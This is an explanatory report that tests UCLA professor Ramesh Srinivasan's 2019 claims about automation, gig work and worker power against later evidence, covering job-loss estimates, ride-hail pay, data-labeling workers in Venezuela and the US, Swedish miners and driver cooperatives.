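# Ramesh Srinivasan on AI, automation, gig work and workers

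## Who is Ramesh Srinivasan, and how many jobs does he expect automation to remove?

Ramesh Srinivasan is a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who writes about how digital technology affects work, politics and culture. He argues that automation and app-based jobs enrich the owners of technology at workers' expense because the owners decide what the technology is for. He wants workers to share in those decisions and in the money.

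Srinivasan earned a degree in industrial engineering at Stanford in 1998, a master's at the MIT Media Laboratory in 2002 and a doctorate in design studies at Harvard in 2005, according to UCLA's page *Ramesh Srinivasan*. At UCLA he also holds an appointment in design and media arts, and he founded the Digital Cultures Lab there. During the 2020 presidential race he was a national surrogate for Senator Bernie Sanders, speaking publicly on the campaign's behalf. He also served on an innovation policy committee for Joe Biden. As of 2025 he was informally advising Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, who has cited his work in a book.

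Automation is the use of machines or software, including AI, to do tasks people used to do. A platform is a company's app or website that matches workers or sellers with customers and sets the terms, as Uber does for drivers and riders. Gig work means short jobs paid by the task, which people usually find through a platform and do without being employees.

Srinivasan has discussed these subjects mostly in writing for general readers, mainly a book and a newspaper op-ed, both from 2019. His website also links to a UCLA magazine piece, *Anxieties Over Automation*, and he has given a Chicago Ideas talk on data and the future of labor, *Explore the Relationship of Data and the Internet with Ramesh Srinivasan*.

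### *Beyond the Valley*

Srinivasan makes his argument more fully in his book *Beyond the Valley*. He grants that Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook make services that most people, himself included, would not want to give up. He objects that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China built the digital world as private property, and that its users have little say in its design and no share in its profits, although taxpayers paid for much of the research behind the internet.

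Srinivasan also argues in the book that engineers who pursue efficiency too narrowly shift the burden onto other people. A shopper gets a cheap parcel quickly, while a small shop closes or a warehouse job gets harder. He sometimes stretches the point. For example, he blames two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 on "AI-powered" safety features that nobody could override, but the software at issue was a conventional flight-control program, not AI in any usual sense.

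Much of the rest is case studies of technology that communities run for themselves, such as the cell phone networks that indigenous communities own in Oaxaca, Mexico. For work, Srinivasan lists basic income, portable benefits, unions, cooperatives and worker councils as ideas to build on. The introduction covers job loss briefly and gives no number. He writes there that automation "threatens to eliminate much of the current job market", while the gig economy has already made wages and benefits less secure.

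### The op-ed of October 2019

Srinivasan's estimate of how many jobs automation will eliminate appeared in the *Los Angeles Times* on October 29, 2019, but the figure varies. On his website, the headline of *Automation is likely to eliminate nearly half our jobs* (Srinivasan, 2019) gives nearly half within 25 years. The newspaper's web address for the same article gives 40%, and the text gives "as many as 47%". The NewsTalkers, a discussion site, reposted the text as *The U.S. Is Unprepared for Workforce Automation*. Srinivasan's writing there seems to begin with "A recent study from Oxford University". The four paragraphs above that line, which predict that AI will make socialism inevitable, appear to be by the person who posted the article and should not be quoted as Srinivasan's.

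Srinivasan cites the Oxford study's prediction that as many as 47% of jobs in developed nations, white-collar and blue-collar alike, will vanish in the next 25 years, and he says the United States is "completely unprepared" for it. In earlier decades, he argues, rising productivity would have raised workers' living standards, but now the gains go to investors and executives, who use the resulting power over politics and markets to keep it that way. He concludes that automation will leave working people poorer and less secure unless the country changes course.

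Srinivasan's central claim is that automation harms workers because of the purpose it is built for, not because of the nature of machines. He writes that companies build today's workplace technology to raise profits by "eliminating many workers and squeezing more out of those who remain". His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software tracks how many breaks people take and how many boxes they scan in an hour, and can generate warnings and even dismissals for those who fall behind. He contrasts this with automation in Swedish mining, where miners now steer their machines by joystick from a control room above ground and have kept their wages and benefits. He says the machinery made their job safer because workers had a say in how the mine introduced it.

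Srinivasan should have handled some of the op-ed's figures more carefully. He compares the median Amazon warehouse wage, $28,466 a year, with the $8,961,187 that Jeff Bezos "makes" in an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that hourly figure comes to $78.5 billion, which is too large to be a salary. It must be the growth of Bezos's fortune, which was mostly Amazon stock. The inequality is real, but he is comparing a worker's pay with a gain in paper wealth.

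### Where the 47% comes from

Srinivasan does not name the Oxford study, but the figure shows that it is *The Future of Employment*, which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published in 2013. Srinivasan called it recent in his op-ed six years later.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled by hand 70 occupations they felt sure about. They labeled an occupation automatable if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then picked nine traits from the database that represent things machines did badly at the time, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. A statistical model learned how those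 traits related to the 70 labels and estimated a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. The estimates ranged widely, with telemarketers at 99% and developers of application software at about 4%.

Frey and Osborne classed any occupation above 70% as "high risk" and calculated that these occupations made up 47% of US employment in 2010.

That is a statement about technical possibility. Frey and Osborne wrote that these occupations might be automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and they expressly declined to estimate how many jobs would be lost. They also left out any new jobs that the same technology might create. Whether an employer abolishes a job that software could do also depends on wages, regulation, customers' preferences and the cost of the machines. The op-ed changed American jobs to jobs in developed nations, the loose time frame to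 25 years, and "at high risk" to "will vanish". The last change matters most, because it turns an upper bound on what could happen into a forecast.

Two weeks earlier, the moderator Erin Burnett had made a similar claim at a Democratic presidential debate, telling the candidates that a quarter of American jobs would disappear in ten years. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, whose report she was drawing on, had written only that a quarter of jobs faced high exposure to automation. In *Automation isn't the only trend affecting workers* (2019), they corrected her but defended much of the worry, noting that American spending on retraining and job matching was at a record low relative to the economy and that workers had lost bargaining power. Srinivasan's claim that the country was unprepared was therefore better supported than his estimate of job losses.

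### Lower estimates from the same years

By the time of the op-ed, a well-known lower estimate was available that better fit a claim about "developed nations". In a 2018 paper for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were highly automatable. They kept Frey and Osborne's idea of bottlenecks and the 70% threshold. But Frey and Osborne gave everybody with the same job title one probability, whereas Nedelkoska and Quintini used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did all day. A bookkeeper who spends her mornings talking clients through their accounts, for example, is harder to replace than one who doesn't. Once the scoring allows for such differences, many jobs drop below the threshold. Another 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%, and Nedelkoska and Quintini thought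 these were more likely to change greatly than to disappear.

Ten months before Srinivasan, Oren Cass had made a similar complaint in the same newspaper, the Los Angeles Times. Cass, then at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it's to help you* that forecasts of mass job loss go wrong by treating each job as a single task that a machine either can or cannot do. He thought that perhaps 5% to 10% of jobs were fully automatable in the coming decades. He also argued that if machines were replacing people quickly, output per worker should have been climbing quickly, but it had grown by only 0.7% a year between 2010 and 2015, compared with 2.1% a year between 1950 and 2000.

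Cass and Srinivasan agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both deny that technology harms workers by itself, and both blame the choices people make. Cass blames the government for schools that cater to the college-bound, environmental rules that make building things costly, and a lax approach to trade and immigration. Srinivasan blames the choices of the people who own the machines. Cass also holds that rising productivity is good for workers whatever its cause, while Srinivasan believes that workers no longer benefit from it.

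All of these estimates are out of date. The experts of 2013 and 2018 were judging machines that could not write a usable page of text. Cass limited his own range to "the technological advancements we can anticipate", and few people anticipated the advances that followed. On one software engineering benchmark, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Frey and Osborne had rated software development among the safest occupations, but it is now a standard example of an exposed one. A low estimate from 2018 therefore does not refute Srinivasan, and actual changes in employment are the better test.

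### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

Srinivasan does not appear to have published a revised number, so the 2019 figure is the one to check. His more recent public comments cover other effects of AI. For instance, UCLA's *How AI is reshaping California election advertising* summarizes his interview with the news outlet CalMatters about AI-generated political messaging. The 2019 figure covers the period to 2044, but assuming an even pace gives a rough yardstick before then. If 47% of jobs disappeared evenly over 25 years, a little under 2% of the original total would go each year, and nearly 7% would go in the 43 months between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

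The most detailed American data for those months come from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Their main exposure score derives from the 2013 method and also rates the tasks in the O*NET database, but for how well a language model could do them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then measured how employment in those occupations changed. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. They see no sign of economy-wide displacement.

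The 6% somewhat overstates job growth across the economy, because a fixed set of firms contains only those that survived, and survivors grow faster than average. Some jobs may also have vanished and been replaced by new ones, even though the total rose. Still, the op-ed's readers would not have expected growth.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones. That shortfall has grown from 15% in the data through July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, while the number of people they let go changed little.

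Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the Stanford result and called the diagnosis flawed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of it predates generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their own summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the results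 as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys, the government's monthly Current Population Survey of households, to see whether recent graduates had unusual trouble finding work in June, July and August 2026. The graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This conflicts with the payroll data less than it may seem to. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a shop counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data. The survey's sample is also far smaller, so it could miss a modest effect on one age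 group.

A French study produced a result much like the American one. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and the young people were aged 21 to 29, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the drop at 28% for junior hires in office jobs, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put it at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Employers were recruiting fewer new people but keeping the ones they had, so these figures do not amount to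 mass job loss. Fewer contracts ended, too, and total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI was not statistically different from that at other firms.

Company announcements get the most attention, but they are a poor guide to how many jobs AI is removing. Researchers at Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, note that some firms that blame layoffs on AI seem to be freeing up cash to invest in it, or cutting staff they hired too freely after the pandemic. Human resources executives see the effect more in posts that firms merge or never fill, which are easy to miss because nobody is dismissed.

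So Srinivasan's forecast, as he worded it, has little support so far. There is some support for a narrower forecast, in which automation affects office work early and beginners most. He was right to include white-collar jobs at a time when many people pictured robots in factories.

The evidence supports Srinivasan's claim about purpose better than it supports his number. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which separate requests that hand a task over to the model from those in which a person works with it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Where they mostly work with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The model is the same in both cases, so its design cannot explain the difference. The cause may be how employers choose to use it, which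 would fit Srinivasan's view that control matters most. It may instead be the work itself, since beginners tend to rely on textbook knowledge, which language models have been trained on, while experienced workers' feel for the job is harder to copy. If that is the main reason, giving workers more say over the technology would help the young less than he hopes.

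## What does he say about gig workers and the people behind AI systems?

Srinivasan believes that the owners of technology decide who benefits from it. This applies most directly to gig workers, because a platform's software sets their pay and picks the jobs they see. In the 2019 op-ed, he grants that people like to choose when and where they work, but he calls the price "painfully high". He writes that gig workers often lack a living wage, health care, education and retirement benefits. He adds that minimum wage laws do not adequately protect them, that the law forbids them to unionize, and that they will probably be among the first workers to lose their jobs to robots.

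Most of these complaints result from gig workers' legal status. Platforms usually treat them as independent contractors, whom the law regards as separate businesses outside most employee protections. A restaurant has to pay a waiter for an hour without customers, but a ride-hailing company generally owes a driver nothing for an hour of waiting, and the driver also pays for the car, fuel and repairs.

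### What the flexibility is worth

Many gig workers do value the freedom. For *The Gig Economy and Alternative Work Arrangements*, Gallup (2018) surveyed 5,025 Americans who had worked in the previous week. About six in ten gig workers with fewer than 30 hours a week did not want more. On Gallup's index of engagement at work, 36% of platform workers were engaged, compared with 27% of traditional workers. But only 60% of platform workers said they were doing their preferred type of work, against 71% of traditional workers. None of these questions measures whether people accept the terms, since a driver may like driving and still think the pay is bad.

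Drivers also have less freedom than the word "flexible" suggests. For *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers* (2022), Li, Lu and colleagues interviewed six ride-hail drivers and held two sessions with labor organizers in Chicago. Drivers chose their own hours, but the app showed them one ride at a time, and they had to accept or decline it on the spot. In most markets they could not see key details, such as the destination or the pay, before accepting, and the app sometimes penalized people who declined too often. One driver with caring duties at home wanted rides that kept her nearby, but she could not set that preference. Some drivers suspected that the app stopped sending them rides when they were about to earn a bonus. Six interviews cannot establish whether this happened, and drivers do not have access to the data needed to check.

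Companies also use software to control employees closely, as in the op-ed's example of Amazon's warehouses. Workers there have a guaranteed minimum wage, which many drivers lack, but they are monitored at least as tightly. Employee status would therefore fix some of what Srinivasan objects to in gig work, mainly the pay and benefits, but leave much of the control in place.

### How many people do gig work

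Srinivasan wrote that 36% of US workers "earn their living as contract labor". He gives no source, but the figure most likely comes from Gallup, which estimated that 36% had a gig arrangement "in some capacity". The freelancing company Upwork and the Freelancers Union had also published a 36% figure for freelancers in 2017.

Gallup defines gig work very broadly, covering freelance designers and delivery drivers but also on-call substitute teachers, office temps, and traveling nurses employed by a staffing firm and sent to a hospital for three months. Many of these arrangements predate smartphones. The 36% also includes people with a traditional main job and a gig on the side, who make up 7% of all workers. Only 29% of workers had gig work as their main job, so Srinivasan overstates even this broad count when he says "earn their living."

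The official count of people working through apps is far smaller. *Electronically mediated work* (2018), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts it at 1.6 million in May 2017, or 1.0% of employed Americans. The count covers people who, in one particular week, did short jobs they found through a website or app that both connected them with customers and handled the payment. It includes main jobs, second jobs and extra work. It excludes a carpenter who finds a client on Craigslist and takes cash, and a barista who makes a coffee ordered by phone.

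| Who counted | What they counted | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Any gig arrangement, in a main or second job | 36% |
| Gallup | Any gig arrangement, as the main job | 29% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, as cited by Gallup | Contractors, on-call, temp and contract-firm workers, main job only, May 2017 | 10% |
| Gallup | Platform work, as the main job | 7.3% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Platform work in any job, one week of May 2017 | 1.0% |

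Different definitions explain most of the gap between 36% and 1%. But Gallup's figure for platform work alone is still seven times the bureau's, even though the two definitions are close. One reason may be that people misunderstand the question. In the bureau's laboratory tests, 4 of the 14 participants who said they had done such work in person had not. So many people wrongly answered yes in the full survey that staff used what respondents had said about their jobs to correct the answers by hand. Gallup may have counted similar mistakes.

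The bureau's own figure is probably too low. A one-week count misses people who drive only occasionally, one member of each household answered for everyone in it, and the interviewers questioned only people already classed as employed.

Newer official numbers are scarce. The bureau asked about app work again in July 2023 but left the answers out of its main release. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes how bureau staff tested revised questions in late 2025. A Federal Reserve survey for 2024, cited in Elite Content Marketer's *gig economy statistics*, found that 4% of adults had done tasks arranged through an app in the previous month. App work is thus a small part of American employment, though far more people work without a standard job.

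### Pay below $4 an hour

Srinivasan attributes his pay figure to "some studies", which he does not name. The most likely source is a working paper that Stephen Zoepf and colleagues at MIT released in early 2018. They surveyed more than 1,100 Uber and Lyft drivers, estimated each driver's costs for fuel, insurance, repairs and depreciation, and subtracted those costs from the driver's revenue. The median profit was $3.37 an hour.

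Zoepf, the lead researcher, revised that number within days of Uber's chief economist pointing out that the researchers had probably misread drivers' answers about income. They had assumed that drivers reported income from all sources, so they counted only the share that drivers said came from ride-hailing. Many drivers had probably reported only their ride-hailing income, so the researchers had reduced a figure that already excluded other income. Zoepf accepted that the question was ambiguous, and his new median was $8.55 or $10 an hour, depending on how one assumes drivers understood it. If this was Srinivasan's source, Zoepf had more than doubled the estimate about a year and a half before the op-ed appeared.

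Srinivasan could have made his point without the $4 figure. A profit of $8.55 an hour was above the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below the minimum in many states. In New York City, a 2018 report for the Taxi and Limousine Commission found that 85% of app drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour, the minimum the city then adopted for them. Median pay also doesn't show how much drivers' profits vary. Two people who drive the same hours can make very different profits if one has an old car that uses little fuel and the other is paying off a new one.

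Some platform workers do earn less than $4 an hour. They label data for AI companies, and most live far from the United States.

### Are gig workers the first to go?

Driverless taxis are a test of Srinivasan's prediction that robots will replace gig workers early. According to Business Insider's *The AI revolution's next casualty could be the gig economy*, Uber offers rides in Waymo's driverless cars in Atlanta and Austin and plans to expand. Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash have started piloting driverless grocery and meal deliveries in Phoenix. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has warned that the decline of driving jobs is a significant challenge for society.

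Uber's arrangement with Waymo shows how replacement would happen on a platform. Unlike an employer who swaps workers for machines, a ride-hailing company doesn't have to dismiss anyone. It can send the next customer to a driverless car, and a driver notices only a longer wait. These job losses will not appear in any count of layoffs.

Robotaxis still do a small share of the trade's work. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time driver gives about 80 rides a week, that is the work of roughly 6,000 drivers, though some of those trips would not have happened without the novelty of a driverless car. Regulators can also slow Waymo's growth. California barred the company from freeways that month after several cars drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless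 freeway trips nationwide but kept running on city streets.

Srinivasan was right about the direction of change for drivers, but the order in which he expected AI to affect jobs is more doubtful. The clearest early signs of AI reducing employment are among young office workers, whose jobs can be automated without robots.

In 2025 Uber also introduced a program that pays its drivers for small tasks that help train AI, such as taking photos and recording audio. This gives drivers another source of income when rides are few. Business Insider raises the possibility that gig workers will train the technology that replaces them. The tasks seem only loosely related to replacing Uber's drivers, because a voice recording does little to teach a car to drive. Labeling pictures of streets is much more directly related.

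### What he has said about data work

Srinivasan has said little about data work, the paid human work that AI systems depend on, such as labeling data, rating answers and moderating content. The op-ed does not mention it. In remarks to the BBC in February 2025, which UCLA reprints, he listed "the energy costs, the labor costs, but also, the surveillance costs" of AI, then talked about surveillance and did not return to labor. He credited the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to open-source developers around the world.

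Royer's *Q&A* (2024), an interview in UCLA's student newspaper about Srinivasan's podcast, *Utopias*, does not mention data workers or gig workers. When Srinivasan talks about people whose contributions AI companies use without giving them a proper return, he mostly means ordinary users and their personal data. But data workers fit his wider argument at least as well as Uber drivers do.

### A family of labelers in Venezuela

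*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an excerpt from a book on Venezuelan data workers, follows a couple called María and Rogelio and their two children. The parents lost their livelihoods in Colombia during the pandemic and went home to Venezuela, where a friend told them about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks. Their 13-year-old son was the first to sign up. He opened a Hive account on an old computer the government had given out to schoolchildren and began working on pictures of streets.

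In this kind of labeling task, the platform typically shows the worker an image and instructions. The worker marks and labels each object the client cares about, here cars, signs, buildings and roads. The worker submits the image, the platform credits a small payment, and another image appears. The client uses many thousands of these labeled images to train a model, which learns from the examples what a car or a sign looks like. Self-driving cars rely on models trained this way.

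The family could withdraw their earnings only once they had made $5 in a week, and Rogelio sent his first earnings to PayPal to check that they were real. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes how Venezuelan workers then often use online brokers or the black market to turn the balance into cash.

The son eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. The whole family joined in and learned from YouTube videos. The children specialized in roads and María in supermarket products. In December 2020 they found a better-paid task, labeling objects in apartments, and made $20 in one day. Within weeks the pay fell sharply and the task disappeared. By summer 2021 they could no longer reach the $5 minimum on Hive.

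Posada interviewed 38 data workers and analyzed web traffic and the workers' instructions. According to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), the workers made as little as 50 cents an hour, and most did not know who they were working for or why. "The algorithm here is the manager", Posada said, which could also describe the Amazon warehouses in Srinivasan's op-ed. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he began collecting the evidence for his new book remotely in 2020 and 2021. That was before ChatGPT, when much of the work was image labeling, so the pay rates may have changed.

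A larger survey from about the same time suggests the family was not unusual. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews with Venezuelan workers, reached through two platforms between 2020 and 2022. Platform data work was the main source of income for three quarters of them, and they spent it mostly on necessities. More than half had a university degree, often in engineering or computing, but an economic collapse had left the workers with few other ways to earn dollars.

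Their dependence gave the platforms power over them. On some platforms Venezuelans made up nearly 75% of the workforce, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), and Venezuelan institutions could not protect them. One platform limited them to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because it wanted a more diverse workforce and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. Some workers wrote scripts to get around the quota, and others disguised their location.

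Companies dispute that they exploit these workers. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the local minimum wage wherever it operates, warns workers about disturbing material and lets them stop a task at any time. But a local minimum wage can be very low. Inflation had reduced Venezuela's to a few dollars a month when María and Rogelio were labeling images.

### Data workers in the United States

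Low-paid data work also exists in the United States, where most of the AI companies are. The Alphabet branch of the Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's study *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Many of these workers are employed by contractors to do work for large technology companies. One worker quoted in the study rates the quality of Google's search results.

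The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker on the median wage who also waits eight unpaid hours a week makes less than $12 an hour overall. The survey is small, and a union that wants to organize these workers helped run it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

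The union concludes that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. This overstates the similarity in pay, since $15 is thirty times the lowest Venezuelan rate, and even a large difference in living costs does not close that gap. The comparison is more accurate about workers' lack of control over their work, because in both countries they depend on tasks that can run out without warning. Among the American workers, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Rushed labels and ratings also hurt the AI companies by making their training data worse.

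Many of these workers share Srinivasan's fear of replacement. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to take over other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to take over their own.

Even so, people have reasons to want this work. The American workers told the union that they valued the work's flexibility and accessibility. Venezuelans formed online groups where they shared good tasks and explained clients' instructions to newcomers, and relatives and neighbors began doing the work together. María and Rogelio told Posada they were grateful for what the platforms had once paid them. They stopped relying on the work because the pay collapsed, and they had no say in that.

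## How would he give workers power and ownership?

María and Rogelio had no say when their pay collapsed, and Srinivasan thinks most workers are just as powerless when an employer or a platform changes its technology. He offers two main remedies in the op-ed. Employees could get a formal say in how their company introduces new machines, as he believes Swedish miners did. Or workers could own the technology through a platform cooperative, which is a platform owned and governed by the people who work, sell or buy through it.

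### The Swedish miners

Srinivasan says the miners moved to a safe control room and kept their wages and benefits "largely through the power of worker councils". He describes these councils as employer-funded bodies that sit on the supervisory boards of European companies.

The miners in Srinivasan's example exist, and the example probably comes from a New York Times article about the mining company Boliden, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *The robots are coming, and Sweden is fine* (2017). At the Garpenberg mine, northwest of Stockholm, Mika Persson sat in front of four screens and used a joystick to drive a loader full of freshly blasted rock, away from the dust and exhaust fumes he would have breathed in its cab. He and his colleagues earned about 500,000 kronor a year, nearly $60,000, and had five weeks of vacation. Srinivasan places the miners above ground, but Persson's control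 room was more than half a mile underground. However, *Robots under Swedish forest breathe life into ancient mines* describes another Garpenberg miner who rarely goes underground anymore and works a machine about 800 meters below him.

The only councils in the Times article are "job security councils", which employers finance and which help people who have lost their jobs find new ones. One in Stockholm said 83% of its participants had found work that year. National contracts between unions and employers' associations set the miners' pay and conditions. In describing worker councils, Srinivasan seems to have combined job security councils with two other institutions, works councils and employee seats on company boards.

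| Institution | Who speaks for workers | What they can do | Present at Boliden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works council, as in Germany | A council that all employees of a workplace elect | Demand information and consultation, and block some changes until the employer agrees terms | No |
| Board seats | Employees or union representatives on the company's board | Vote on strategy and investment, usually as a minority | Yes |
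| Swedish union bargaining | National unions and their local branches | Set pay, and negotiate before major changes at work | Yes |

A German works council has the strongest rights over technology. An employer needs the council's consent to introduce equipment that can monitor how staff behave or perform, which would cover the scanners and software in Amazon's warehouses. The employer pays the council's costs. Workers elect separate representatives to the supervisory board.

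Sweden had works councils after the Second World War, until a new law in the 1970s gave their tasks to unions. A Swedish employer must now negotiate with the union before it decides on an important change, such as driverless trucks. If they can't agree, the employer can go ahead. Unions also appoint two or three board members at most companies with 25 or more employees, too few to outvote the shareholders' side.

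Srinivasan was right that organized workers helped make automation acceptable in Sweden, but he credited the wrong institution. About two thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union, compared with about a tenth in the United States. The miners could also rely on public health care, free education and generous unemployment benefits. Sweden's minister for employment, Ylva Johansson, told the Times that the country would protect workers but not jobs. A council at one American warehouse could not provide widespread union membership or these public benefits, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the Swedish example.

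Such a council might be illegal in the United States. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars employers from running or funding a labor organization, because companies had used in-house unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. When Volkswagen wanted a German-style works council at its Tennessee factory, lawyers generally advised that the workers would have to join an independent union first.

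The miners were also lucky. At another Boliden mine, Kristineberg, annual output rose over three decades from about 350,000 tons to close to 600,000, while the workforce stayed at about 200. Each worker produced about 70% more, and Boliden didn't have to cut jobs, because it could sell the extra ore on a world market. A company that can't increase its sales would need fewer people after the same improvement, however much say its workers had.

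Sensors at Garpenberg track every worker, much as Amazon's software does. Boliden uses the data for safety and ventilation, which fits Srinivasan's view that a technology's purpose matters more than the machine. But purposes can change once the sensors are in place. *Mining 4.0* (Lööw, Abrahamsson and Johansson, 2019) studies mining automation from the worker's side. It expects attractive jobs in safe control rooms if companies use automation correctly, but also warns of lost privacy and more stress.

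### What board seats do for workers

The best evidence on employee board seats comes from a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of their supervisory board seats. The government then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones had to keep the seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before the change with firms founded shortly after it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so a lasting difference between them was probably due to the board seats.

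The economists found no effect on wages or on workers' share of the firm's income. This counts against Srinivasan's expectation that a share of control will bring a share of the gains. Investment, if anything, was higher in the firms with workers on the board, which contradicts the old objection that owners will stop buying machines if workers can claim part of the return. A third of the seats gives workers information and a hearing, but the shareholders' representatives can outvote them by voting together. The economists didn't test works councils, whose power to withhold consent may do more to change how a company uses technology.

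### May gig drivers form a union?

Board seats and works councils are for employees, so they don't help gig workers. Srinivasan says gig workers are also "forbidden to unionize". That was an overstatement in 2019, and it is now wrong for ride-hail drivers in two states.

The 1935 act excludes independent contractors. Drivers can still set up an association and call it a union, but federal law lets Uber refuse to bargain with it and drop drivers for joining. Drivers who agree on a minimum fare also risk breaking antitrust law, which can treat them as competing businesses fixing prices.

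A state can remove the antitrust risk by authorizing the bargaining and supervising it closely. Seattle tried to authorize bargaining on its own in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the city lacked the necessary backing from the state. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hail drivers the right to unionize and bargain in November 2024. California's legislature followed in 2025 with AB 1340, which took effect in January 2026 and covers about 800,000 drivers. Once a union shows enough support among active drivers, the companies must negotiate with it over matters such as pay and removal from the app. Uber and Lyft accepted the law as part of a deal that also cut the insurance they must carry. The drivers remain independent contractors, and the law does not cover people who deliver meals.

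Employees have stronger rights, but using them can still be risky. The editors' introduction to *Democratize the Internet*, Jacobin's 2019 interview with Srinivasan, begins with Google firing four workers that November. Google accused them of violating its data security policies, while the editors wrote that they had been trying to organize a union. The editors counted Srinivasan and Sanders among those who want to confront big technology companies rather than appease them.

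Drivers have sometimes won a lot without any right to bargain. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents both yellow-cab and app drivers, helped win a cap on the number of ride-hail vehicles in New York City and minimum pay for app drivers. It did this by pressuring the city's regulator, which could impose terms on Uber and Lyft. Regulation of this kind may be the closest American equivalent to the Swedish arrangement, since it sets standards for a whole trade.

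### If drivers owned Uber

Srinivasan's other remedy is worker ownership. To explain platform cooperatives, he asks readers to imagine Uber "if Uber drivers owned significant equity in the company". A cooperative would give drivers more power than this example suggests, because each member normally has one vote, however much money they have put in. In an ordinary company votes go with shares, so drivers who held a fifth of Uber would receive a fifth of any dividends but lose any vote in which the other shareholders all opposed them. When Uber went public in May 2019, it let long-serving drivers use a cash bonus to buy stock, but they gained no influence over fares.

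The Drivers Cooperative in New York City is the closest match to Srinivasan's example. It grew out of classes for drivers and launched publicly in May 2021, when hundreds of drivers received ownership certificates. For *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) spent three months with the cooperative in 2024 and conducted 16 interviews with founders, drivers and staff, including one with a group of five board members. Members elected the board, though the bylaws reserved two seats for staff and gave riders an advisory role. A founder told Fifty by Fifty (2022) that board positions rotate under term limits because drivers in such posts tend to turn into "a set of bosses".

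The drivers' elected board and the managers who answer to it decide what to charge, but they have little room, because the cooperative would lose passengers if it charged much more than Uber and lose drivers if it paid them much less. New York's pay rules also set a minimum for drivers' pay. Uber's surplus belongs to its shareholders. The cooperative returns any surplus to its drivers as an annual dividend, according to In These Times' *The Gig Economy Needs Worker-Owned Apps*, and its bylaws set aside some revenue for drivers in need and for social movements.

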